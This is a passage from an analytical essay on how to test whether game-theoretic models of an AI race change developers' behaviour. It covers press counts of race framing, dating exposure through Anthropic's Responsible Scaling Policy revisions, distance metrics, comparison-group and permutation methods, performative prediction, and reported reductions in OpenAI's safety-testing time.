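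A written rule is the easiest grade of use to date, because it has a text and usually an effective date. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish are the obvious place to look. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023, and that 11 other companies had followed by early 2026. People can apply a rule without knowing or believing the model behind it. They can also ignore the rule, so a tester needs some record that staff consulted it when a relevant case arose.

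### How often the press has used race language

Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, made the most systematic counts of race language. The first, *Mainframes* (2020), covered more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. CSET looked for descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. The number of articles with this frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most used the frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share aimed to motivate a change of policy or to criticise the frame itself. The count therefore includes articles arguing that AI is not an arms race.

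Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, extended the count to 325 US news sources and to the end of 2020. They found 1,702 uses of the competition frame in 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, or about 1.4 per cent. In 2020 there were 728 uses, more than two-fifths of the nine-year total. But coverage of AI had grown just as fast, and the frame's share that year was 1.3 per cent, close to the nine-year average. The share had again peaked in 2015 and later levelled out. Dating the spread of race language by the raw count would therefore give 2020, but dating it by the share would give 2015, before China had published its national AI plan and before most of today's developers were competing seriously.

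The search also picked up a good deal of ordinary business talk, because it matched words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. Some of the articles must have been about software firms competing for customers. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30 per cent. AI companies made up 36 per cent of the organisations that the articles mentioned, and US government bodies 17 per cent.

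CSET's series stops two years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and later studies of race language can't extend it because they used different material. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words of speech and writing about AI in the EU, the UK and the US. Race was one of the four dominant frames, and industry speakers used it far more consistently than academics or campaigners. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses frequently appealed to national rivalry and several senators then took up the connection between American values and unhindered development. This suggests that race language passed from companies to legislators, at least in those hearings. Neither study gives a yearly rate, so they can't show when race language became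 more common.

### Candidate dates from 2016 to 2026

Single events date the start of exposure more precisely than press counts do. The table lists events that could mark that start for some US actor, and the grade of exposure each would support.

| Date | Event | Grade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | Senator Ted Cruz warns at a hearing against ceding AI leadership to China and Russia | Language | Roll Call |
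| 2017 | China publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and US defence and technology circles start to talk of a contest | Language | Transformer |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg tells the Senate that restrictions would help Chinese competitors | Reasoning, perhaps for show | Transformer |
| 2021 | The US National Security Commission on AI urges tighter export controls and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI | Reasoning | Transformer |
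| October 2022 | The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips | Rule, aimed at the rival's speed | Transformer |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first safety policy allows it to loosen its limits in an emergency that a reckless rival causes | Rule, for extreme cases | Williams and Freund |
| 2024 | Essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei urge democracies to build powerful AI first | Reasoning | Transformer |
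| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its clause about rivals | Rule | Williams and Freund |
| November 2024 | The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI | Reasoning | Rendall and colleagues |
| Summer 2025 | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" to win the race | Language | Roll Call |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes some of its strongest safety commitments depend on competitors | Rule | Williams and Freund |
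| September 2026 | President Trump declares "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | Language | Rendall and colleagues |

Several of these dates are nearly useless because something else happened at the same time. The chip controls came a month before ChatGPT. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took R1 as proof that the race was close and that the president had been right to revoke the order. Sacks used race reasoning here, but only after the decision, so his remarks can't date the thinking behind it. Other changes have no date. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that leading AI labs moved gradually, over about two years, from promising benefits for everyone to warning of a contest between nations.

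The events also rarely lead back to a formal model. The October 2022 controls come closest. Transformer, citing reporting by Wired, traces them to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which issued *Racing to the Precipice* as a technical report. CSET's *Mainframes* cites that paper in a footnote, so people at CSET knew of it by 2020. But they cited it while warning that race talk could lead great powers to neglect safety, whereas the controls were meant to keep the United States ahead. A shared employer shows little more than that the officials could have come across the model.

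### Anthropic's policy as a worked case

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. Earlier versions set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, and attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise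 to follow alone.

Appendix A of the policy lists commitments that depend on competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to | Delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
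| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| None of these | Nothing that depends on competitors | No commitment |

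This is a reaction function, because Anthropic's level of caution depends on its rivals' capabilities and safeguards. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a longer lead can be safer. But their leader becomes safer in proportion to its lead, whereas Appendix A has a single step, from no extra commitment with a narrow lead to the full standard with a clear one. The promise to match careful competitors fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma.

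If two equally advanced developers both adopted the appendix, the outcome would depend on where they started. If both could already show that their models were safe, each would have to keep up with the other. If neither could, the appendix would not oblige either to slow down first, though improvements that take few resources might still spread between them. Williams and Freund, giving their own views in an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

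They first reacted rather negatively, worrying that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. After studying it more closely, they became more positive, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the same three scenarios, as well as an April addition under which the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

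The policy is good evidence that Anthropic was using race reasoning by February 2026, but poor evidence that a published race model caused the change. Neither the introduction nor Appendix A refers to one, and economists were writing about collective action problems long before anyone modelled an AI race. Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting, denies in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he sees the race to powerful AI as "a coordination problem". He thinks slowing down might make sense if the rest of the industry would reliably do the same, but he doesn't find that plausible. His main reason for the revision was that the old policy had design flaws. For example, it would soon have required protection against attacks by states, which he thought Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally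 drastic.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that only partly concern rivals. Tests had left it unsure whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would struggle to meet the highest requirements. Any of these could have led a company that had never heard of a race model to weaken its policy. Internal drafts that cited a race model, or a decision that changed after a briefing on one, would be more convincing evidence of a model's influence.

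The date is also uncertain, because earlier versions of the policy already had an escape clause. Williams and Freund report that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped to develop such policies, had proposed a clause of this kind when it introduced them in 2023. The policy therefore included race reasoning from the start, and the 2026 changes mainly affected how prominent that reasoning was and which case counted as normal.

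Even people close to the company disagreed about how to read the older text. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that his writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses. If many employees did treat the pause as unconditional, the clause was in the text for years before it affected much of their work.

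### Choosing a date before looking at the outcomes

A tester should first write down which model is under test and which grade of exposure counts, then date each actor separately. For a rule, the criterion might be the first published text that makes an actor's own safeguards depend on a rival's. Anthropic's date would then be September 2023, or October 2024 if the clause has to cover ordinary competition as well as emergencies. Either criterion is defensible if the tester chooses it before seeing how Anthropic's safety effort changed.

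A document shows that exposure had begun by a certain date, but rarely shows when it began. It is safer to treat the start as an interval and leave the doubtful months out of both the "before" and "after" periods. For Anthropic, that could mean leaving out everything from September 2023 to February 2026, so that by December 2026 there would be less than ten months of data for the "after" period. The tester should also decide in advance how long to allow for a decision to show up in the data, because a company can rewrite a policy in weeks but may take a year to shift its computing budget.

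The evidence of exposure must be separate from the outcome. Using Version 3.0 both as proof that Anthropic had adopted race reasoning and as the weakening of safety that a race model predicts would make the test circular. If the policy is used to date the exposure, the outcome has to be measured another way, such as by spending or the time allowed for safety testing.

The tester should use a date that coincides with a large shock only if there is no alternative. October 2022 and January 2025 are bad choices for this reason, however important the events were. If several dates remain plausible, the tester should name one as the main date and report the results for all of them. With ten dates and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40 per cent if the results were independent. Because the tests would share most of their data, the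 true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

It also helps to run the same comparison on dates when nothing relevant happened. If safety spending moves towards the model's predictions as much after an arbitrary day in 2019 as after the chosen date, a long-running trend is the more likely explanation.

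## Step three: measure the distance and separate the model's effect from other causes

Once the prediction and date are set, a tester can measure how far behaviour was from the prediction before and after that date. Explaining the change is harder. In Chicago, the options exchange and the pricing formula appeared in the same spring, so their effects are hard to separate. AI races also provide less data, because there are far fewer developers than options and the developers publish little.

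### A formula for the distance

A race model may predict several things at once, such as the share of a lab's budget that goes to safety and the number of days the lab spends testing a new system before release. The distance is the average gap between prediction and observation. Dividing each gap by a scale lets the tester combine percentages with days:

D = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − mᵢ| / sᵢ

Here yᵢ is an observed value, mᵢ is the value the model predicts and n is the number of values. sᵢ is the standard deviation of that measure across labs before the model spread. Each gap is an absolute value, so a lab that tests for longer than the model predicts can't cancel out one that tests for less time.

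Suppose a model predicts that a lab will spend 10 per cent of its budget on safety and test for 20 days. Before the model spreads, the lab spends 16 per cent and tests for 80 days. Dividing the gaps by scales of 4 percentage points and 40 days gives 1.5 for each, so the distance, which is their average, is also 1.5. After the model spreads, the lab spends 12 per cent and tests for 60 days. The scaled gaps are now 0.5 and 1, so the distance has halved to 0.75. Without the scales, the first distance would be 33, nearly all of it from testing time, and it would change if testing time were measured in weeks.

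The tester should fix the scales before looking at the later data. If labs became more varied and the tester recalculated the scales, the distance could shrink even though the average gap stayed the same. Measurement error also increases the measured distance, because absolute gaps don't cancel out. If a lab tests for exactly as long as the model predicts, but its records are off by a standard deviation of 10 days, the average measured gap is about 8 days. Halving the error with better records would cut the gap to 4 days, which looks like convergence. Chicago's option data also improved while the fit was improving.

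The signed gaps are also worth reporting, because a lab that goes from 15 days above the prediction to 15 days below it has shifted by 30 days, but its distance is the same.

### How free parameters can produce any result

In the full-information model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety, and the analyst has to supply the enmity. Suppose a leader's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while its safety falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The same data can then support three different findings:

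| Enmity the analyst assumes | Gap before | Gap after | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in both periods | 0.4 | 0.1 | Convergence |
| 0.25 in both periods | 0 | 0.5 | Divergence |
| 0.25 before and 0.6 after | 0 | 0 | Perfect fit throughout |

The analyst has just as much freedom in choosing the perceived risk. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the hazard is below 0.5 and a leader slows down when it is above 1. An analyst who can choose the perceived hazard after seeing what the firms did can set it to 0.4 to explain a race or 1.1 to explain restraint.

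Fitting the model's parameters to the "before" period makes the gap between model and data in that period as small as possible, which biases the test towards divergence. Fitting them to the "after" period biases it towards convergence. Researchers can avoid both biases by writing down the parameter values before seeing the outcomes and taking them from other evidence, such as a survey of staff or data on other labs.

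If the evidence supports only a range, the tester can report the result for the whole range. In the example above, an enmity of 0.4 gives gaps of 0.3 before and 0.25 after, and an enmity of 0.6 gives 0.47 and 0. The leader moves towards the model at both ends of the range, by 0.05 at an enmity of 0.4 and by 0.47 at 0.6.

When a model has two equilibria, the tester must also decide which one to measure the distance from. At a hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's model allows both racing and pacing. Belief in a race might cause firms to switch from pacing to racing, but their distance from the model as a whole would be zero before and after the switch, because both behaviors fit the model. The tester should therefore measure the distance from the racing equilibrium alone.

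### Why behaviour might move towards a model anyway

At least five other causes can shrink the distance:

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives sharpened | Customers start paying much more for the newest system | Less exposed labs with the same customers speed up just as much |
| Labs learned by experience | A lab loses business after a slow release and hurries the next one | Changes follow each lab's own setbacks, whatever its exposure |
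| Labs that didn't fit dropped out | Slow labs go bankrupt or sell themselves to fast ones | The labs that survived have hardly changed |
| Conditions changed | Public benchmarks show each lab how close its rivals are, as a full-information model assumes | Changes follow the benchmarks, even in labs that never used the model |
| The model was fitted to the behaviour | A theorist watches labs hurry and writes a model in which they do | The convergence began before the model appeared |

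Dropouts can have a large effect on the measured distance. If a model predicts 20 days of testing and five labs test for 20, 30, 40, 90 and 120 days, the average gap is 40 days. If the two slowest labs then close, the average gap falls to 10 days, although no lab has changed how long it tests. A tester can avoid this by following the same labs throughout and reporting separately on those that leave.

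Learning by experience is difficult to rule out because many economic models assume it. In the rational-expectations approach, as MacKenzie describes it, the actor "knows as much" as the economist. Race models that solve for an equilibrium similarly assume that each lab already responds in the best way to its rivals. If that assumption is true, a lab learns nothing from reading the model.

Sharper incentives can also result from the model itself. If race talk persuades investors to put more money into the fastest labs, that funding is part of how the model has its effect, and adjusting for it would remove part of what is being measured. The tester has to decide beforehand which changes are background and which could be results of the model.

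### Projecting the old trend

An interrupted time series compares what happened after a date with what the earlier trend would have produced. Suppose a lab's testing time has been falling by 4 days a quarter and stands at 60 days when the lab adopts a race model. If the trend continued, testing would take 44 days a year later. If it actually takes 30 days, it has fallen 14 days further than the trend would have taken it.

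This rules out a steady drift, which a plain before-and-after comparison can't. It needs many observations from before the date, and a straight line predicts poorly over long periods, if only because testing time can't fall below zero. The bigger weakness is that anything else that happened around the same date could have caused the break.

A comparison group helps separate the model's effect from other causes, because a shock that hits every lab should also show up in the labs that didn't adopt the model.

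### A comparison group in structural biology

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used a comparison group to study races among scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In their model, a scientist who spends longer on a project does better work but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects most and do their worst work on them.

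Hill and Stein tested the prediction with the Protein Data Bank, a public repository of these structures that records objective measures of quality, including how fine a detail the experiment could resolve. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known before the work began. Among ordinary university and company labs, projects at the 90th percentile of potential took about two and a half months less than those at the 10th, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

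Rushing might explain the quality gap, but important proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only about 10 per cent, but the proteins could still be harder in less visible ways. Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural-genomics groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and had much less reason to race. Only 19 per cent of these groups' 4,219 structures led to a publication, compared with 83 per cent of the 16,215 from other labs.

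The structural-genomics groups finished more than a year sooner, largely because they often released a structure without writing a paper. Comparing average speeds could therefore have wrongly suggested that competition slows scientists down. Hill and Stein instead compared slopes, meaning how much speed and quality changed as a project's potential rose. This comparison removes the effect of any hidden difficulty that affects both groups equally.

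Quality fell with potential in both groups, but much more steeply in the ordinary labs. Of the 0.7 standard deviations, about 0.3 also appeared in the structural-genomics groups, and Hill and Stein attribute the remaining 0.4 to competition. By the same method, competition sped up high-potential projects by more than four months. They consider the 0.4 conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have cared a little about being first, in which case subtracting their slope also removes some of the effect of competition. The estimate would be too high if hidden difficulty rose faster with potential in the ordinary labs, though the two groups' quality was similar for low-potential projects.

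This study can't serve as a convergence test of race models because its groups differ in their incentives, and such a test needs labs with similar incentives but different exposure to the models. It does measure one of the rival causes, and the effect is large. Scientists hurried and did worse work because they stood to lose credit, an explanation that doesn't require them to have read a model of a race.

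Hill and Stein's survey experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of belief. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was very unlikely. Among 309 respondents, the first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also planned only 3.4 per cent fewer quality checks. The project was imaginary, and about nine in ten of the scientists they contacted did not complete the survey. Still, the larger effect on speed is a reason to measure speed and care separately at AI labs, because a lab could shorten its schedule a great deal while dropping few of its tests.

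Comparing slopes would also suit AI. A race model predicts that labs test less when a rival gets close. If less exposed labs cut 5 days of testing for every month of lead they lose, and more exposed labs cut 8, the extra 3 days need explaining. This comparison removes permanent differences between the groups, such as how long each normally tests.

### An invented example with six labs

The figures in this example are invented. A race model predicts that labs will test new systems for 20 days. Three labs adopt the model and three similar labs don't.

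| | Testing before | Testing after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed labs (average) | 120 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| Less exposed labs (average) | 110 days | 40 days | 70 days |
| Difference | | | 30 days |

The exposed labs cut 100 days and now match the prediction exactly, while the less exposed labs cut 70. If the exposed labs would also have cut 70 days without the model, only the other 30 could be its effect, and comparing only before and after would overstate the effect as 100 days.

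Even the 30-day estimate depends on whether the change is measured in days or percentages. The less exposed labs cut their testing by 64 per cent. The same percentage cut would have taken the exposed labs from 120 days to about 44, leaving 24 days of their reduction to attribute to the model. Either calculation is defensible, so the tester has to choose one in advance.

The main assumption is that both groups would have changed equally without the model. *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (2026) describes a way to build comparison groups from forecasts of what each unit would have done without the treatment. The forecasts can be wrong for individual units, but their average error must be the same in both groups. If forecasts of testing time are 10 days too high for all six labs, the errors cancel. If they are right for the less exposed labs but 10 days too high for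 the exposed ones, 10 of the 30 days are forecast error rather than an effect of the model. This could easily happen if the most ambitious labs are both the most eager readers of race models and the quickest to cut testing.

When exposed labs speed up in a race, their rivals may speed up in response, even if those rivals have never heard of the model. Suppose this response accounts for 20 of the 70 days. Without the model, the less exposed labs would then have cut only 50 days, so its effect on the exposed labs would be 50 days instead of 30. Labs in a separate market would be less likely to react, but their incentives would also be less similar, and no choice of comparison group fully avoids this trade-off.

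### How little six labs can prove

An exact permutation test compares the real result with the results under every other way of choosing which labs to call exposed. There are 20 ways to choose three labs out of six. The one-sided p-value is the share of those choices that give a difference at least as large as the real one, in the predicted direction. Since the real choice always counts, the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 20, or 0.05, however large the effect.

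Suppose the three exposed labs cut 110, 100 and 90 days and the other three cut 80, 70 and 60. Each exposed lab cut more than any of the others, so the p-value is 0.05. If the exposed labs had instead cut 120, 105 and 75, the average difference would still be 30 days, but one other choice of three labs would give a larger difference, so the p-value would double to 0.10.

Measuring each lab more often makes the averages more precise but doesn't add any labs. With eight labs, four of them exposed, the smallest possible p-value falls to 1 in 70. Different adoption dates help more, because if all six labs eventually adopt the model on different dates, there are 720 possible orders and the smallest p-value is 1 in 720. Staggered dates also make it unlikely that a single shock explains every change. These calculations assume that each order was equally likely, which is doubtful when labs choose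 for themselves.

Larger samples matter even when the researcher controls who sees a prediction. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose detecting performativity by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome and a 5 per cent significance level, they estimate the minimum number of cases in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

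where a and b are the probabilities of the outcome under the two predictions. If a prediction raises the probability from 50 to 70 per cent, each group needs 47 cases. If it raises it from 30 to 90 per cent, six are enough. They call the combinations that a given sample is too small to detect "regions of indistinguishability". The formula is also somewhat optimistic, because it finds the sample in which the expected difference only just reaches significance. A real effect of that size would go undetected about half the time.

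With only a dozen leading AI developers in the world, a convergence test would probably miss any effect that wasn't enormous. A flat or insignificant result from six labs is therefore very weak evidence that a race model had no influence.

The labs in a sample also may not be typical. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that affect both a sample and the population it comes from. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. Labs that publish their testing times may follow debates about racing more closely than secretive labs, which could be reacting quite differently.

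### Three further checks

If a model affects behaviour, stronger exposure should usually have a stronger effect. Labs with a written rule should move furthest, and labs that have only heard race language should move least. This pattern is evidence against a shock that hit all labs equally. Comparing grades of exposure also makes better use of a small sample. Six labs can be put into three grades of two in 90 ways, so a perfect ordering has a p-value of about 0.01. The pattern can't rule out that the labs most determined to race were also the ones that wrote the rules.

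A placebo outcome is something that a rival cause would change but the model wouldn't. If a shortage of engineers is the real reason for shorter safety tests, it should also reduce maintenance on systems already on sale. A race model gives a lab little reason to neglect that work, at least if different staff do it and it doesn't delay the next release. So if maintenance fell as sharply as testing, the shortage would be the better explanation. Choosing a good placebo is difficult, because a lab that believes it is in a race may take staff from any other work, including maintenance.

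Predictions unique to one model help to separate its influence from that of competition in general. For example, a distant laggard should become more careful under one race model but go at top speed under another. A tester can calculate how far laggards' behaviour is from each prediction. If users of the first model move towards its prediction and away from the second model's, general haste is a poor explanation. The evidence would be stronger still if users of the second model moved the other way. It would not completely rule out self-selection, because laggards that already wanted to slow down may have chosen the model that justified it.

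### Performative prediction

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they deploy a predictive model and then train the next version on the behaviour that followed. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and co-authors introduced a framework for this called performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that it centres on a distribution map, which gives the data that would result from deploying each possible model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

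The earlier example, in which a forecast p leads to an outcome of 0.3 + 0.5p, shows how a model can become stable. A forecast of 0.2 produces an outcome of 0.4. If the forecaster then publishes 0.4, the outcome is 0.5, and publishing 0.5 makes it 0.55. The gap halves each time, and both numbers approach 0.6, the stable point. Perdomo and co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges in this way when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give the forecaster no reason to change the model. A different model might still do better once people had responded to it.

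Theorists revise race models too, so a tester has to keep to one version. In the example, a tester who always used the latest forecast would see the distance shrink from 0.2 to almost zero and report convergence. Measured from the original forecast of 0.2, the distance doubles to 0.4, so a tester who kept to that version would report divergence.

Perdomo and co-authors' framework compares worlds with different models in use, but a convergence test needs to compare a world with a model to one without. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework doesn't consider a world with no model in use, so it can't define the effect of deploying one. In the forecasting example, publishing a forecast of zero leads to an outcome of 0.3, but publishing nothing might lead to a different outcome. For AI, the missing world is one in which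 nobody had published or used a race model, and a comparison group is an attempt to estimate what would have happened in it.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when researchers can find such effects without an experiment, and proves that this is impossible in general if the situation completely determines the prediction. Suppose a race model recommends 2 units of haste for each unit a rival gets closer, and labs speed up by 3. The data would look the same whether labs ignored the model and sped up by 3 in response to the rival alone, or followed the model's recommendation of 2 and added 1 because of the rival.

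They identify three ways out, all of which require a record of the predictions people received:

- Predictions vary at random. A bank could learn how interest rates affect defaults by assigning some rates by chance, though regulation generally prevents this. At AI labs, it might be luck that one team heard a briefing on race models and a similar team missed it.
- Predictions jump at a threshold while everything else changes smoothly. Anthropic's policy has such a step, because its commitment to delay depends on having a significant lead. Decisions just above and just below the step would make a good comparison, but the policy gives no number for "significant", and one company faces few such decisions.
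- The prediction is a more complicated function of the situation than people's direct response to it. If labs responded to a rival's closeness in a straight line and the model's recommendation followed a curve, any curve in their behaviour would reveal the model's influence.

The last method is hard to apply to race models. An accurate model describes how labs would respond to their incentives even without it, so their direct response follows the same pattern as the model's recommendation. The more accurate the model was to begin with, the less of its effect this method can detect.

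A tester could also estimate the model's effect from repeated observations. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) estimates how an online platform's actions affect what its users consume, without random assignment, by modelling consumption over time. The method depends on repeated interaction between the platform and its users. AI labs release major systems much less often than that, so a tester would probably have to study more frequent decisions, such as monthly allocations of computing power.

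### When the distance grows

A race model can reduce racing, and so increase the distance, if people take it as a warning and slow down or press for rules. But the distance could also grow because of an outside shock, or because labs have stopped using the model.

Comparing the two groups can often show whether the model's influence faded, the model acted as a warning, or something else affected both groups. In the invented example, the exposed labs ended at 20 days of testing and the others at 40. If the exposed labs later return to 40 days while the others stay there, the model's influence has most likely faded. If the exposed labs go on to 60 days, fading can't fully explain the increase, and it becomes more plausible that the model acted as a warning. If both groups rise by the same amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as a new law or a serious accident. Records of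 why managers changed course would help, especially if managers had raised their estimates of the chance of disaster after reading the model and before the delay.

A warning can also have an effect while the raw distance shrinks. In a variant of the example, exposed labs cut testing from 120 days to 90, while less exposed labs still cut it from 110 to 40. Both groups moved towards the predicted 20 days, but the exposed labs moved 40 days less, so the model may have slowed their cuts.

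Opposite reactions can also cancel out. Suppose two exposed labs both test for 60 days. One reads the model as a reason to hurry and cuts testing to 30 days, while the other reads it as a warning and extends testing to 90. Their average distance from 20 days is 40 both before and after, although the model changed what each lab does. With so few labs, publishing every lab's change is better than relying on the average.

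A successful warning makes its own forecast look wrong. Suppose the chance that labs race is 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. A forecast of 80 per cent lowers the chance to 50 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent would be accurate, but it would leave the chance of a race at 60 per cent, so a forecaster who cares about safety might prefer to publish the inaccurate one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* likewise finds that accurate predictions of social events are often undesirable.

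Sometimes no forecast can be right. Suppose labs have an 80 per cent chance of racing if the published forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and a 20 per cent chance if it is higher. Every forecast up to 50 per cent is too low, and every higher one is too high. The proof that a correct forecast exists assumes that the labs' response changes continuously with the forecast, and race models with thresholds give some reason to expect jumps in that response.

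*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes forecasting what will happen if some condition holds. If a warning persuades every lab to keep testing, the forecast "Labs will cut testing to 20 days" becomes false, but "If labs cut testing to 20 days, accidents will become more likely" can still be true. *Racing to the Precipice* makes both kinds of claim, since it derives how far teams will cut safety and how dangerous the cuts would be. If labs race less, the distance from its prediction about cuts increases, but this isn't evidence against its claim about their danger.

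This separation works only if the warning affects accidents only through testing time. If it also leads labs to design better tests, an accident after 20 days of testing becomes less likely than before, and the conditional forecast changes too.

Gaming, which MacKenzie and Bamford describe as a mechanism of counterperformativity, can increase the distance without making anyone more careful. For example, if regulators used a race model to inspect mainly labs with a close rival, a lab might delay publishing its best results to appear further behind. Published results would then overstate the leads between labs, and the model would predict more caution than the labs showed. To detect this, a tester would need a measure of capability that the labs don't control.

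## Applying the test to AI developers

There is still too little public evidence on AI developers to run a convergence test. A tester would need the same measure of care or speed for several labs, from before they began to use race reasoning until well after. Release dates are the only public data close to this, and they show little about safety.

| Measure | Who records it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
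| Time allowed for safety testing | Nobody regularly. Journalists have obtained figures from insiders | A few figures for OpenAI, published in April 2025 |
| Intervals between releases | Companies, in dated announcements | Continuous |
| Safety reports | Companies, which decide which models to cover | Most major models since 2023 |
| Clauses about rivals | Companies, in their safety policies | Since September 2023 |
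| Delayed or withheld models | Companies, when they choose to announce it | Scattered cases before 2026, several since July 2026 |
| Share of resources spent on safety | Nobody publicly | Isolated figures |

### Testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who described fewer resources as well as less time (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days to evaluate o3, a later model that reasons at length before it answers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week.

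If "days" means a week, testing time fell by about 96 per cent from six months. Race models predict a fall, and the sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. But these are two observations from one company, and they may not measure the same thing. The six months could be the whole time between finishing a model and launching it, and the days could be only the time that particular testers had access.

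OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so it had built automated evaluations that could keep up, and that it still used experts for slower "deep dives". This is plausible as far as it goes, since software can run thousands of questions through a model in the time a person needs to ask a few.

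Automation doesn't explain all of the testers' complaints, because OpenAI also seems to have cut the coverage of its tests. It had promised to check whether specially trained versions of its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such testing requires custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini includes one such result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models.

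The number of days between the final model and its release leaves out some testing, because testers sometimes work on a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training. A former employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI said that they were almost identical to the final models. The 2025 framework also moved the risk of mass persuasion to other company policies (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), so testing under the framework could become shorter simply because it covered fewer risks.

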